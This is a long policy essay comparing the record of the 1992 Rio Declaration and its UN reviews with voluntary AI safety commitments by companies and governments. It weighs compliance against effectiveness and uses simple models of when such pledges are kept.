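# What the Rio Declaration's record suggests for voluntary AI safety commitments

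## The Rio Declaration and the voluntary AI commitments

The Rio Declaration on Environment and Development is a list of 27 principles that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. It has no legal force of its own. Governments have met several times since then to review what they had done to keep their promises, so there are decades of evidence on the results. In voluntary AI safety commitments made since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to test those models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and publish information about them. Governments have also made promises to one another, mostly vaguer ones. These commitments are not legally binding either, so the Rio record may be a guide to how they will turn out.

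### The Earth Summit and its declaration

The UN Conference on Environment and Development, or Earth Summit, ran from 3 to 14 June 1992 and drew participants from 179 countries, by the UN's count. The original hope was for an "Earth Charter" that would set out the legal rights and duties of states. According to Handl (2012), in *Declaration of the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment*, the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, rejected a treaty-style draft because it put environment ahead of development, and the negotiators settled for a short declaration. Even that emerged only after the committee's chairman, Tommy Koh of Singapore, intervened and sent it to Rio as his personal text. Only the United States wanted to reopen the text at the summit, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–14 June 1992* (1992) reports. It found no support and instead filed written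 reservations, including one to the "right to development" in Principle 3.

According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a declaration is binding only if the parties meant to create legal obligations. Some declarations are treaties, such as the one Britain and China made on Hong Kong in 1984. But governments often choose the word because they only want to "declare certain aspirations", and the guide gives the Rio Declaration as an example. Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning norms without legal force. Hard law binds those who accept it, as a state accepts a treaty, or those who fall under it whether they agree or not, as a company falls under a statute.

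A conference adopted the Rio Declaration, although it is commonly described as signed by over 175 states. States sign and ratify treaties, whereas conferences approve declarations, as the Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions* page explains. The United Nations' *Agenda 21* page has "more than 178 Governments" adopting the text, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it that December. The error is small, but it makes the declaration sound more like a treaty than it is. A signature comes from one identifiable government, which usually then has to ratify the text at home. When a conference adopts a declaration by consensus, no government has to take any further step.

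The principles themselves are a mixed lot. Some are statements of outlook that nobody could breach, such as Principle 25, on the interdependence of peace, development and environmental protection. Others concern how states treat their neighbours, for instance by warning them of an environmental emergency. A third group is about what governments do at home, and there the wording of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) ranges from fairly definite to almost empty:

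- Principle 10, on public participation: "each individual shall have appropriate access to information" that public authorities hold about the environment, along with a chance to take part in decisions and access to the courts.
- Principle 15, on precaution: where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not plead scientific uncertainty as grounds for putting off "cost-effective measures". States are to apply this "according to their capabilities".
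- Principle 16, on making polluters pay: national authorities "should endeavour to promote" the idea that the polluter should, "in principle", bear the cost, with due regard to the public interest and without distorting trade.
- Principle 17, on environmental impact assessment: an assessment "shall be undertaken" for proposed activities "likely to have a significant adverse impact" that need a national authority's decision.

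Principle 17 is the closest of the four to a rule that an official could apply. People can disagree about what counts as "significant", but an outsider can at least find out whether an assessment exists. It is hard to think of conduct that would clearly violate Principle 16. Principle 15 falls somewhere between them because it rules out one excuse but leaves open what a government must do.

A non-binding text can still contain rules that are binding under customary international law, which consists of rules that states have come to accept as binding through long practice. Handl points out that some of the Rio principles already reflected custom in 1992, or that governments expected them to shape it. The clearest case is the duty in Principle 2 not to damage the environment of other states, which the International Court of Justice has since confirmed as custom. A state that ignores this duty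 breaks customary law, even though the Declaration itself is not binding.

### The other Rio texts

"Rio" is often shorthand for everything that came out of the summit, which produced five texts with different legal standing (Sessions, 1993, *Products of the 1992 Earth Summit*). Governments adopted three non-binding texts by consensus: the declaration, a statement of principles on forests, and Agenda 21, a voluntary action plan hundreds of pages long. They also opened two binding conventions for signature, on climate change and on biological diversity, and representatives of more than 150 countries signed each.

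Agenda 21 matters most here because the later reviews, including those of 1997 and 2002, mainly examined progress on it. The UN also set up a Commission on Sustainable Development to monitor that progress. The negotiators were careful to limit their obligations. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they replaced "compliance" throughout the chapter on international law with the weaker "effective, full and prompt implementation". They also softened the language on how the new commission would handle national reports.

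Binding texts were not always more demanding than voluntary ones. The climate convention was binding but set no mandatory targets or timetables for cutting emissions, largely because US negotiators insisted on leaving them out. Principle 17 of the Rio Declaration is not binding, but it is more definite about what a government should do. Legal force, precision and whether anyone is responsible for checking compliance are separate properties. Separating them helps in comparing the AI texts, which all lack legal force but differ considerably in the other two.

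### What companies and governments have promised on AI

The first large set of AI promises came from companies. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple in July 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In it the companies undertake to:

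1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming);
2. work toward sharing information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users tell when audio or images are AI-generated;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they tested them;
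7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

It is much easier to check whether a company has published a report on a new model than whether it is "empowering trust and safety teams", which is part of the seventh commitment. Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than any on the market, which already included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, those commitments did not apply to a company whose models trailed the leaders. Wang and colleagues note that for the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

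The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, and the White House called them a first step toward binding obligations. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments.

The Bletchley Declaration is closer to Rio in form, because states made it. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the text at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. New Zealand joined a year later. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own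 national policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024. Only the meeting had a date. The text is a few pages long and uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. Companies made no commitments in it, and the governments only encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. Another document from the summit, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), does include companies alongside governments.

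Six months later, at the summit in Seoul, companies went further. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. (Ten governments and the EU also issued a separate Seoul Declaration.) The companies repeated almost every item on the White House list as current best practice. Each also made a new commitment to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set out how the company tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does about them.

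The full wording is in AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company's framework has to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company will keep its models below them. If the company cannot do so, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a strong promise, and it came with a deadline for the framework, whereas the Rio Declaration has no deadlines.

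The qualifications to these commitments are just as important. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. It may withhold information when publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to judge whether it is following its own framework. On that wording, a company with no outside reviewer could satisfy the clause by saying so.

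### Keeping a promise and changing something

Suppose a company promises that outside experts will test every new model before release. If it already planned to do that, it will keep the promise, but the promise will have changed nothing. Now suppose a rival that had no plans for outside testing makes the same promise, then has experts test seven of its next ten models. The rival has broken its promise, but seven models were tested that otherwise wouldn't have been.

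*Compliance* means doing what a commitment says, for whatever reason. *Effectiveness* is the change in behaviour or conditions that the commitment causes, compared with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without it. The first company complied fully with a commitment that had no effect, while the rival failed to comply with one that was effective.

The legal scholar Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives real cases of the first kind. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas that roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch, so they restrained hardly anyone. Compliance was nearly perfect on paper, though it later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. After the Soviet collapse, successor states met the terms of many environmental treaties because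 their factories had closed. Raustiala concludes that high compliance can even be a sign of low effectiveness, since the parties may have promised only what they were already doing.

Researchers can't observe what a government or company would have done without making a promise. They have to estimate it, for example by comparing conduct before and after the promise, or by comparing those who made it with similar parties who did not. This is difficult with AI companies because several were already red-teaming their models when they promised to. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the commitment changed what they did. The same difficulty applies to Rio, since a government that passed an environmental law in 1995 might have passed it without the summit.

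### Where the two sides part

One side expects the AI pledges to fare as the Rio promises did, with companies and governments restating them at summit after summit but changing their conduct little. The other side thinks the AI pledges can do better because they are narrower, fewer parties made them, and legislators can turn them into statutes. The two sides disagree on four points.

1. Does non-binding text turn into law? Some of the Rio principles did and others did not, so the argument is over which of them the AI pledges resemble, and whether the law would arrive in time to matter.
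2. Does legal force matter more than the design of the review? If promises fail for want of legal force, a better review procedure will not rescue them. If they fail because nobody compares specific promises with specific results, it might.
3. Do AI companies keep their word? This is partly a matter of record by now, although a record of compliance leaves the counterfactual open.
4. Who checks? Rio had a standing UN commission, with softened powers. The White House commitments, as Wang and colleagues point out, came with no mechanism for monitoring them, and the nearest thing the Seoul pledges have to a review meeting is the series of AI summits.

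## What the reviews of the Rio promises found

Governments reviewed the Rio promises at three large UN meetings, in New York in 1997, Johannesburg in 2002 and Rio in 2012. In between, the Commission on Sustainable Development met every year to follow progress. The reviews were mostly negative, but they are weaker evidence about the Rio Declaration than they seem, because they mainly examined Agenda 21 and nobody had defined success in advance.

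### New York, 1997

The UN General Assembly held a special session from 23 to 27 June 1997 to review Agenda 21. Fifty-three heads of state and government spoke, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *19th Special Session of the UN General Assembly* (1997). Governments adopted a long programme of further action and a six-paragraph Statement of Commitment. In the statement, they acknowledged some good results but expressed deep concern that overall trends for sustainable development were "worse today than they were in 1992".

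The statement was short because it replaced a longer draft that delegates could not agree on. They had worked for months on a political declaration for their leaders to adopt, and by the last week the draft ran to 26 paragraphs. They disagreed about aid, commitments with deadlines and even the definition of sustainable development. When a group of finance ministers offered a passage on money, nine countries objected, including the United States, Germany, India and Saudi Arabia. On the final morning the organisers withdrew the draft. The Assembly's president, Razali Ismail of Malaysia, had the six-paragraph replacement ready that afternoon.

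One participant told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that the declaration had faced a dilemma from the start, because it would be superfluous if it only summarised the programme of action, and somebody would refuse to sign it if it went further. Others blamed the chairman, Mostafa Tolba of Egypt, for circulating a draft before delegates had formally stated their positions.

Governments found it fairly easy to agree on a critical review of their progress since Rio. The programme of action opened with a fifteen-paragraph assessment, and delegates had settled every word of it before the session began. In it they agreed that the global environment had continued to deteriorate, that income inequality had grown and that they had yet to carry out many of their commitments. They had more trouble agreeing on what they would do about it, and by when. The European Union, for example, proposed an international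 tax on aircraft fuel, which by one estimate could have raised $2 billion to $3 billion or more. It had to settle for a call for further studies, with the tax itself in a footnote.

Governments had made some progress. They had brought a convention on desertification into force, reached agreements on migratory fish stocks and on marine pollution from land, and begun talks on hazardous chemicals. Delegates also agreed to set up a forum on forests, which some participants called the session's "only positive outcome". Campaign groups, which security guards had kept out of informal talks before Rio, addressed the General Assembly alongside heads of state.

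Governments promised that the next review, in 2002, would show "greater measurable progress", though they had only begun to discuss which indicators to use.

### Johannesburg, 2002

Kofi Annan, then the UN Secretary-General, published his assessment in December 2001, eight months before the Johannesburg summit. In the United Nations' *Implementing Agenda 21* (2001), he found progress toward the Rio goals "slower than anticipated", with conditions in some respects worse than ten years earlier. He saw four gaps:

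- Governments still made environmental and development policy separately.
- Patterns of consumption and production had not changed in any major way.
- Policies on finance, trade, investment and technology did not fit together, and short-term considerations drove them.
- The money for Agenda 21 had not arrived, and arrangements for transferring technology to poorer countries had not improved.

Annan's staff based the report on reviews by the UN agencies responsible for the various chapters of Agenda 21. The UN was therefore partly assessing its own work, which makes the poor assessment more believable. Annan's proposals included a fourfold increase in resource efficiency in rich countries within 20 to 30 years and wider use of renewable energy, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Outlines Vision for Building Secure Future* (2001).

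The World Summit on Sustainable Development took place from 26 August to 4 September 2002, with more than 21,000 participants. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *WSSD* (2002), many regulars of the UN process were unenthusiastic and felt that the summit was happening because it was on the calendar. Governments adopted a political declaration and a Plan of Implementation. The declaration, printed in the United Nations' *Report of the World Summit on Sustainable Development* (2002), includes the sentence "The global environment continues to suffer" and lists shrinking fish stocks, spreading deserts and the loss of species. Governments reaffirmed the Rio principles and Agenda 21, and undertook to monitor progress "at regular intervals", without specifying an interval.

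The Plan of Implementation was more specific. It has over thirty targets, although many of them came from earlier agreements such as the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's anti-poverty targets for 2015. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin picked out these among others:

- halve the proportion of people without sanitation by 2015;
- reduce the loss of biodiversity by 2010;
- restore fisheries by 2015 to the level that gives the largest catch they can sustain;
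- establish a representative network of protected marine areas by 2012;
- produce and use chemicals in ways that do not harm health or the environment.

Governments could not agree on a target for renewable energy, so the EU and a group of other countries issued a separate declaration calling for one. The United States stated for the record that it did not consider the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich countries carry more of the burden, legally binding.

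The Johannesburg summit also gave official standing to partnerships, which were voluntary projects that governments, companies and campaign groups set up outside the negotiated text. The United States announced $970 million for water and sanitation, while 21 other water initiatives submitted to the UN were worth at least $20 million in total.

Governments responded to a poor record on old promises by making new ones, some of which were easier to check. One was to halve the share of people without sanitation by 2015. Data can show whether that happened, but there is no similar test for whether governments kept to the polluter-pays principle.

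### The source of the 2007 finding

Popular accounts of the Rio Declaration sometimes say that, by 2007, the evidence suggested it had achieved little of what it set out to do for the environment. This claim comes from an encyclopedia entry by Robert Palmer and Melissa Nursey-Bray. There was no review in 2007, though the date makes the claim sound like the result of one.

Their entry is on pages 1512 to 1514 of the *Encyclopedia of environment and society*, edited by Robbins (2007), which has five volumes and 2,105 pages. The publisher's page for Gale's *Encyclopedia of Environment and Society* gives the number of entries as more than 1,200. The year 2007 is only the publication date, not the date of any measurement. Three pages on the whole Declaration are also too few to study how some 175 governments had behaved.

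The entry is reasonable evidence of what informed writers thought fifteen years after Rio. But they probably based that view on the same record that the 1997 and 2002 meetings examined, so citing all three as separate findings likely counts the same evidence more than once.

### The scorecard

The closest thing to a systematic review of the Declaration itself came just before its twentieth anniversary. The UN's Division for Sustainable Development commissioned it from the Stakeholder Forum for a Sustainable Future, which had followed the Rio process for two decades. The work ran from May to November 2011 and produced a detailed volume, *Review of Implementation of the Rio Principles* (Schneeberger, Stoddart and Ullah, 2011), and a synthesis with grades, *Review of implementation of Agenda 21 and the Rio Principles* (Dodds, Schneeberger and Ullah, 2012).

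For this desk review, the researchers read academic papers, UN documents and think-tank reports, and added a few illustrative case studies. The Forum's staff wrote first drafts, the UN division commented on them, and outside experts revised them. Two assessors then graded each of the 27 principles and each of 39 chapters of Agenda 21, and gave a short reason for each grade. The four possible grades were excellent progress or fully achieved; good progress or on target; limited progress or far from target; and no progress or regression.

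Both assessors gave 17 of the 27 principles the grade "limited progress". The other ten include every principle on which the assessors disagreed and any that both graded lower, so they did not necessarily go well. Dodds and colleagues consider Principle 8, on reducing unsustainable consumption and production, a clear failure. They are more positive about several principles that legislators and courts had taken up, including those on public participation, precaution and impact assessment.

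The pattern was similar for Agenda 21. Both assessors gave most chapters "limited progress". The chapters on consumption, human settlements and protecting the atmosphere got the lowest grade. Only five chapters got "good progress" or better from both assessors: those on campaign groups, local authorities, science, international institutions and international law.

The high grades mostly went to chapters about creating institutions and procedures, and the lowest to chapters about conditions in the world. This reflects both the promises and the way they were graded. One assessor marked the chapter on international institutions as already achieved because the UN had created the bodies it called for. The other listed the Commission on Sustainable Development among the achievements, while noting concern about whether it could fulfill its mandate. Both were judging compliance. For the chapter on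 the atmosphere, however, the assessors looked at worldwide greenhouse gas emissions, which no single government controls. A government that had done everything in that chapter would still have shared in the bad grade.

Dodds and colleagues acknowledge that their summary assessments "do not pretend to represent an unbiased and objective evaluation". The review also shows signs of haste, giving the projected growth of world population to 2050 as 30% in one part of its discussion of Principle 8 and 50% in another. It uses almost the same wording about rising consumption as a reason for the grade on Principle 8 and for the grade on Agenda 21's consumption chapter, so the two sets of grades are not independent. The figure of 17 out of 27 is a useful, considered opinion from a small number of well-informed people rather than a measurement.

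Some principles would have been hard for anyone to assess. Principle 1 states that people are "entitled to a healthy and productive life in harmony with nature". Schneeberger and colleagues point out that a productive life and harmony with nature can conflict, for instance when higher living standards put more pressure on nature, which makes it hard to tell how far anyone has implemented the principle.

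### Aid after Rio

As Dodds and colleagues describe the 1992 bargain, rich countries would take the lead in changing how they produced and consumed, and would help developing countries with money and technology. Developing countries, in turn, would grow in less damaging ways. Agenda 21 was expected to cost $625 billion a year. Aid was supposed to double to $125 billion a year, and many expected the money to come from the "peace dividend" at the end of the Cold War.

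Instead, aid fell from $62.4 billion in 1992 to $48.7 billion in 1997, a drop of 22%. It did not pass $60 billion again until 2002. In 2010 it reached a record $129 billion, more than the original goal, although eighteen years of inflation had made that goal much easier to reach. Rich countries had also promised to work towards giving 0.7% of national income, but in 2003 only Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden gave that much.

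This is the clearest failure in the Rio record. There was a rough target, statisticians counted the money every year, and the total fell for five years.

### Rio again, 2012

Governments returned to Rio in June 2012 for the Rio+20 conference. During the two years of negotiation, the draft outcome document at times ran to more than 200 pages. Reactions to the final text were mixed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that critics complained of "kicking the can" down the road, while others looked to what the General Assembly might make of it later.

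The organisers also invited anyone to make a voluntary commitment. By the close they had almost 700, with $513 billion in financial pledges from governments, companies and others, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The total is impressive, but it counts only what was promised. The conference also decided to replace the Commission on Sustainable Development, which was supposed to follow up on such promises.

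### How the Commission on Sustainable Development worked

The Commission was a compromise. Dodds and colleagues recount that some governments wanted to turn the Trusteeship Council, a principal organ of the UN that had almost no territories left to supervise, into a council for sustainable development, while others wanted no follow-up body. They settled on a commission under the UN's Economic and Social Council. The Commission first met in June 1993.

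After Johannesburg the Commission worked in two-year cycles, which went roughly like this:

1. Governments chose a cluster of themes for the cycle. For 2004 and 2005, for example, the themes were water, sanitation and human settlements.
2. Governments that wished to do so sent in national reports on those themes, and UN staff prepared overviews.
3. In the first year, delegates met in New York to discuss progress and obstacles, together with representatives of business, trade unions, campaign groups and others.
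4. In the second year, governments tried to agree on policy recommendations, which had no legal force.
5. The Commission moved on to the next cluster.

No step in the review cycle required anyone to compare a particular government's promises with its results. The UN Secretary-General's report *Lessons learned from the Commission on Sustainable Development* (2013) found that the Commission's reviews were weak. Reporting was voluntary. Governments submitted 405 national reports on particular themes between 2004 and 2011, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development, but their methods varied too much for direct comparison between countries.

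The agendas were also crowded, with several large subjects in each cycle. The ministers who attended were environment ministers, who rarely control a country's budget or its energy and trade policy. Two sessions that were supposed to produce recommendations ended without agreement. Session 15, in 2007, dealt with energy and climate change, and session 19, in 2011, covered themes including transport, chemicals and waste.

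Water was the exception among the Commission's decisions, which generally gave delegates no specific list of commitments to return to and no dates for doing so. At session 13, in 2005, governments made commitments on water and sanitation and scheduled follow-up for the review sessions of 2008 and 2012.

Some accounts of the Commission are more favourable. UN News (2013) credits it with prompting action that led to international agreements on energy, oceans and sustainable consumption, and with giving small island states a voice. Its work also led to the UN Forum on Forests, which adopted a non-binding instrument on forests in 2007. Much of this praise comes from a statement by John Ashe, who had once presided over a Commission session. But Dodds and colleagues, who also criticise the Commission, credit it with early work on long-lasting toxic chemicals and on trade in hazardous chemicals,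 both of which later became the subjects of binding treaties. They describe the Commission as starting discussions and then passing them to other bodies for formal negotiation. IISD reports that participants at the Commission's final session also praised its ability to set the agenda and its openness to outsiders.

These accounts are compatible. The Commission seems to have been good at getting subjects onto the international agenda but poor at checking what governments then did about them.

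Its successor, the High-level Political Forum on Sustainable Development, first met on 24 September 2013. Since 2016 the Forum has tracked progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, which governments adopted in 2015. The goals have 169 targets, many with numbers and a 2030 deadline. Governments write their own progress reviews, which are still voluntary, but by 2025 nearly every UN member had presented at least one. Results have been much weaker than participation. The UN's 2025 progress report found that only 35% of the targets it could assess were on track or making moderate progress, and that 18% were in a worse position than in 2015.

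Having numerical targets has made it possible to state the shortfall precisely. It has not made governments close it.

### What worsening trends can show

Each step in the argument that the Rio Declaration failed needs more care than it usually gets. The argument is that governments adopted the Declaration and reviewed it, and the reviews found that things had got worse.

The meetings of 1997 and 2002 were not mainly about the Declaration. The UN reviewed the principles separately in 1997, as Schneeberger and colleagues mention, but the famous line about trends being worse than in 1992 described the state of the world rather than judging the 27 principles.

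The principles contain no numerical targets, so each reviewer has to decide what counts as success. For Principle 17, on environmental impact assessment, a reviewer could look at the number of countries that require assessments, the share of large projects that get one, or the number of projects that changed because of one. The grade could easily drop from one measure to the next. Dodds and colleagues report that assessments have become a common part of national planning but often turn into a "tick box" exercise. Both supporters and critics of the Declaration could cite these findings.

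The largest gap in this reasoning is that a trend can worsen even when a declaration works. If a country's pollution rises from 100 units to 120 in the decade after it adopts a declaration, but would have reached 130 otherwise, the declaration prevented ten units of pollution. Pollution can also fall for reasons unrelated to a declaration, as it did when post-Soviet factories closed.

Many economic changes in the 1990s could have hidden an effect of either kind. In *Implementing Agenda 21*, the United Nations reports that world exports grew 6.4% a year over the decade. Average growth in developing countries rose from 2.7% a year in the 1980s to 4.3%. In the formerly planned economies, output shrank an average of 2.5% a year, and in the worst cases production halved within three years. These changes would have affected how much people consumed and polluted, whatever governments had agreed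 in Rio.

Economic growth can outweigh improvements in efficiency. Dodds and colleagues cite estimates that over about 25 years the world cut its use of natural resources per unit of economic output by around 30%, while its total use rose by around 50%. These figures imply that output more than doubled (1.5 divided by 0.7 is about 2.1). A reviewer could see failure or progress depending on whether they looked at total use or efficiency. The estimates don't show how much of the efficiency gain was due to Rio, and the period began before 1992.

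The same reasoning gives the Declaration's defenders little support, because the possibility that a text had a hidden effect is not evidence that it did. Aid is the hardest case for them, since they would have to argue that it would have fallen by even more than 22% without the Rio bargain. This is possible, because the end of the Cold War had removed one of the main reasons for giving aid, but none of the reviews offers evidence for it.

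The reviews are therefore better evidence about compliance than about effectiveness, and their findings on compliance are fairly consistent. Governments often kept promises to create a body, open a negotiation or write a plan. One survey found that by 2002 more than 6,000 local authorities had adopted some kind of policy or activity for sustainable development, although interest later seems to have faded and nobody has repeated the survey on that scale. Governments did much less when a promise meant spending money or restraining consumption.

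The promises that AI companies made in Seoul divide in a similar way. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time. A company that holds back a model because its risks are too high could lose revenue and its place in the market, so a good record of publishing frameworks would be weak evidence that companies will hold back risky models.

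## The case that AI pledges will repeat Rio's record

People who expect the AI pledges to fail usually argue from companies' incentives rather than from Rio. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept a vague promise.
2. When outsiders cannot tell, the company will abandon the promise once keeping it becomes costly.
3. The AI pledges are vague, and the ones that matter most are costly to keep.
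4. So companies will abandon them.

In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin (2026) argues much of this case against the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page text on 29 September 2026. Martin used to be deputy director of the US committee that screens foreign investment for security risks. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The signatories of the Joint Commitment wrote only that they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Martin writes that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because they are unfalsifiable. The companies used "will" only when promising to meet regularly to set standards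 and best practices.

Martin also argues that the text does not change commercial incentives. Companies have limited money, staff and computing power. Moving these to safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as one spent on making models more capable. According to a Reuters report that Martin cites, Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, so it has little room for spending that earns no return.

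Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026) reports that Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding" but that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between companies would reduce the risks. Wheeler and Levin's *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Brookings, 2024) had warned that a lack of enforceable standards would lead to a "race to the bottom".

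Dodds and colleagues, who graded the Rio principles, reached much the same conclusion about governments. They found that many principles had entered national or international law without leading to meaningful action, and that without enforcement "there is little to ensure that States comply". They also found that whenever trade conflicted with the need to rethink consumption, "trade wins". These are the judgements of a few experts, but they cover both the lack of checks and the pressure of cost.

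### How much an outsider can check

Some vague promises can be checked. Wang and colleagues, who also consider the eight White House commitments vague, used the commitments' own words to write 30 yes-or-no questions. They then answered every question for each of 16 companies from what the companies had published.

Their method has limits that support the pessimists' case, though. One of their questions is whether a company takes steps to protect children. A yes shows that the company took some steps, but these may not have been adequate. If the answer is no, the company may only have failed to disclose its steps, since just one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Vaguely worded commitments can therefore still be checked, but the vagueness makes a check less likely to expose a company that has done too little.

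This problem is more serious for the Seoul pledges. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the companies had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds above which they would hold back a model. An outsider can see whether a company's framework contains a threshold, but it is much harder to show that the company has crossed it, because the company sets the threshold itself and can change it.

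Clear wording would not be enough if companies did all the checking themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 ways of governing deployed AI models under each of four scenarios. It finds industry self-regulation the weakest scenario and the only one that blocks any of the 20 outright. The three it blocks all need an independent body to vouch for companies' claims, which companies that set their own standards cannot provide.

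Some AI pledges are precise, such as the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by a set date. But companies have been less precise about the pledges that would be expensive to keep, which strengthens the argument that AI pledges will fail.

### Why a good compliance record can mislead

An obvious reply to the pessimists is that parties often keep agreements nobody enforces. By the 1990s a group of scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, had found that states mostly complied with their treaties and that the threat of punishment had little to do with it. They blamed failures on unclear wording, lack of capacity, or social and economic changes that governments could not control, and they recommended technical help, better dispute settlement, and more openness.

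Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but dispute what follows from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The players make few mistakes in either district, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, so she can learn very little from the number of mistakes unless she knows how hard the pieces were.

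States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. High compliance may therefore mean only that they promised little, as it did with the whaling quotas. Downs and colleagues define an agreement's *depth* as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They think most treaties are shallow, so compliance with them is poor evidence of whether states would comply with deeper ones.

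They also give a reason why depth and punishment should go together. In their model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100% and agree to equal cuts. If one cheats, the other returns to high tariffs for some number of periods. A deeper cut benefits both countries, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. For a cut of 5%, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating. Even if the punishment lasts forever, the largest cut they can sustain is about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the general result is that more ambitious agreements need stronger penalties.

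Downs and colleagues cite the real example of the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement to reduce pollution in that sea. Governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping. They provided no way to enforce what was left, and pollution then increased.

On this view, an AI company that publishes all its safety reports on time is keeping an easy commitment, and holding back a profitable model would be much harder.

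Downs and colleagues admit that their argument "fizzles" if parties seldom have much to gain by cheating. They also think new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. If safety work became much cheaper, or if customers began to insist on it, companies might honor demanding pledges without any threat of punishment.

The rival school also has a point about some AI pledges. Wang and colleagues note that the White House asked even companies that largely do not develop models to strengthen security around model weights. When such a company does nothing, the most likely explanation is that the promise did not suit its business.

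### When a review deters: an illustration

A simple model shows how checking and cost interact. Suppose that a company gains *g* by breaking a pledge. A review takes place *T* years later and has a probability *p* of exposing the breach, in which case the company loses *r*, for example in lost customers. The company values a loss next year at a fraction *d* of the same loss today. If it cares only about these gains and losses, it keeps the pledge when

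*p* × *r* × *d*^*T* ≥ *g*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *r* = 10, *p* = 0.3, *d* = 0.9 and *g* = 2. If the review comes after one year, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 × 0.9 = 2.7. This is more than the company would gain by breaking the pledge, so it keeps its word. If the review comes after five years, the expected loss is only 1.77, and the company breaks the pledge. The tipping point is about 3.8 years.

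A slightly better review can make up for a long delay, since raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.34 is just enough to make the five-year review work. But if the temptation, *g*, doubles to 4, even an immediate review fails with *p* at 0.3, because the expected loss cannot exceed 3.

The model is too pessimistic in two ways. It treats a company as one calculating person, although some of its staff may care about safety for its own sake or may leak what they know. It also leaves out the accidents that breaking a safety pledge can cause, which would hurt the company even if no one ever held a review.

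Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It takes *r* as given, but exposure doesn't hurt a company unless customers, investors or legislators react. The chance of exposure probably falls over time, because staff move on and the company retires the AI model in question. A company can also rewrite a pledge instead of breaking it, as the Seoul text allows. If it does so openly, it may lose much less than a company that a reviewer catches breaking a pledge.

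### Rivals gain from a competitor's restraint

Competition may make AI pledges harder to keep than most environmental ones. If ten countries each emit 100 units of pollution and one cuts its emissions to 80, the total falls from 1,000 to 980, a small improvement whatever the other nine do. But if ten companies could each release a model that helps people make biological weapons and only one holds back, anyone who wants that help can still get it from the other nine companies, which also gain the customers.

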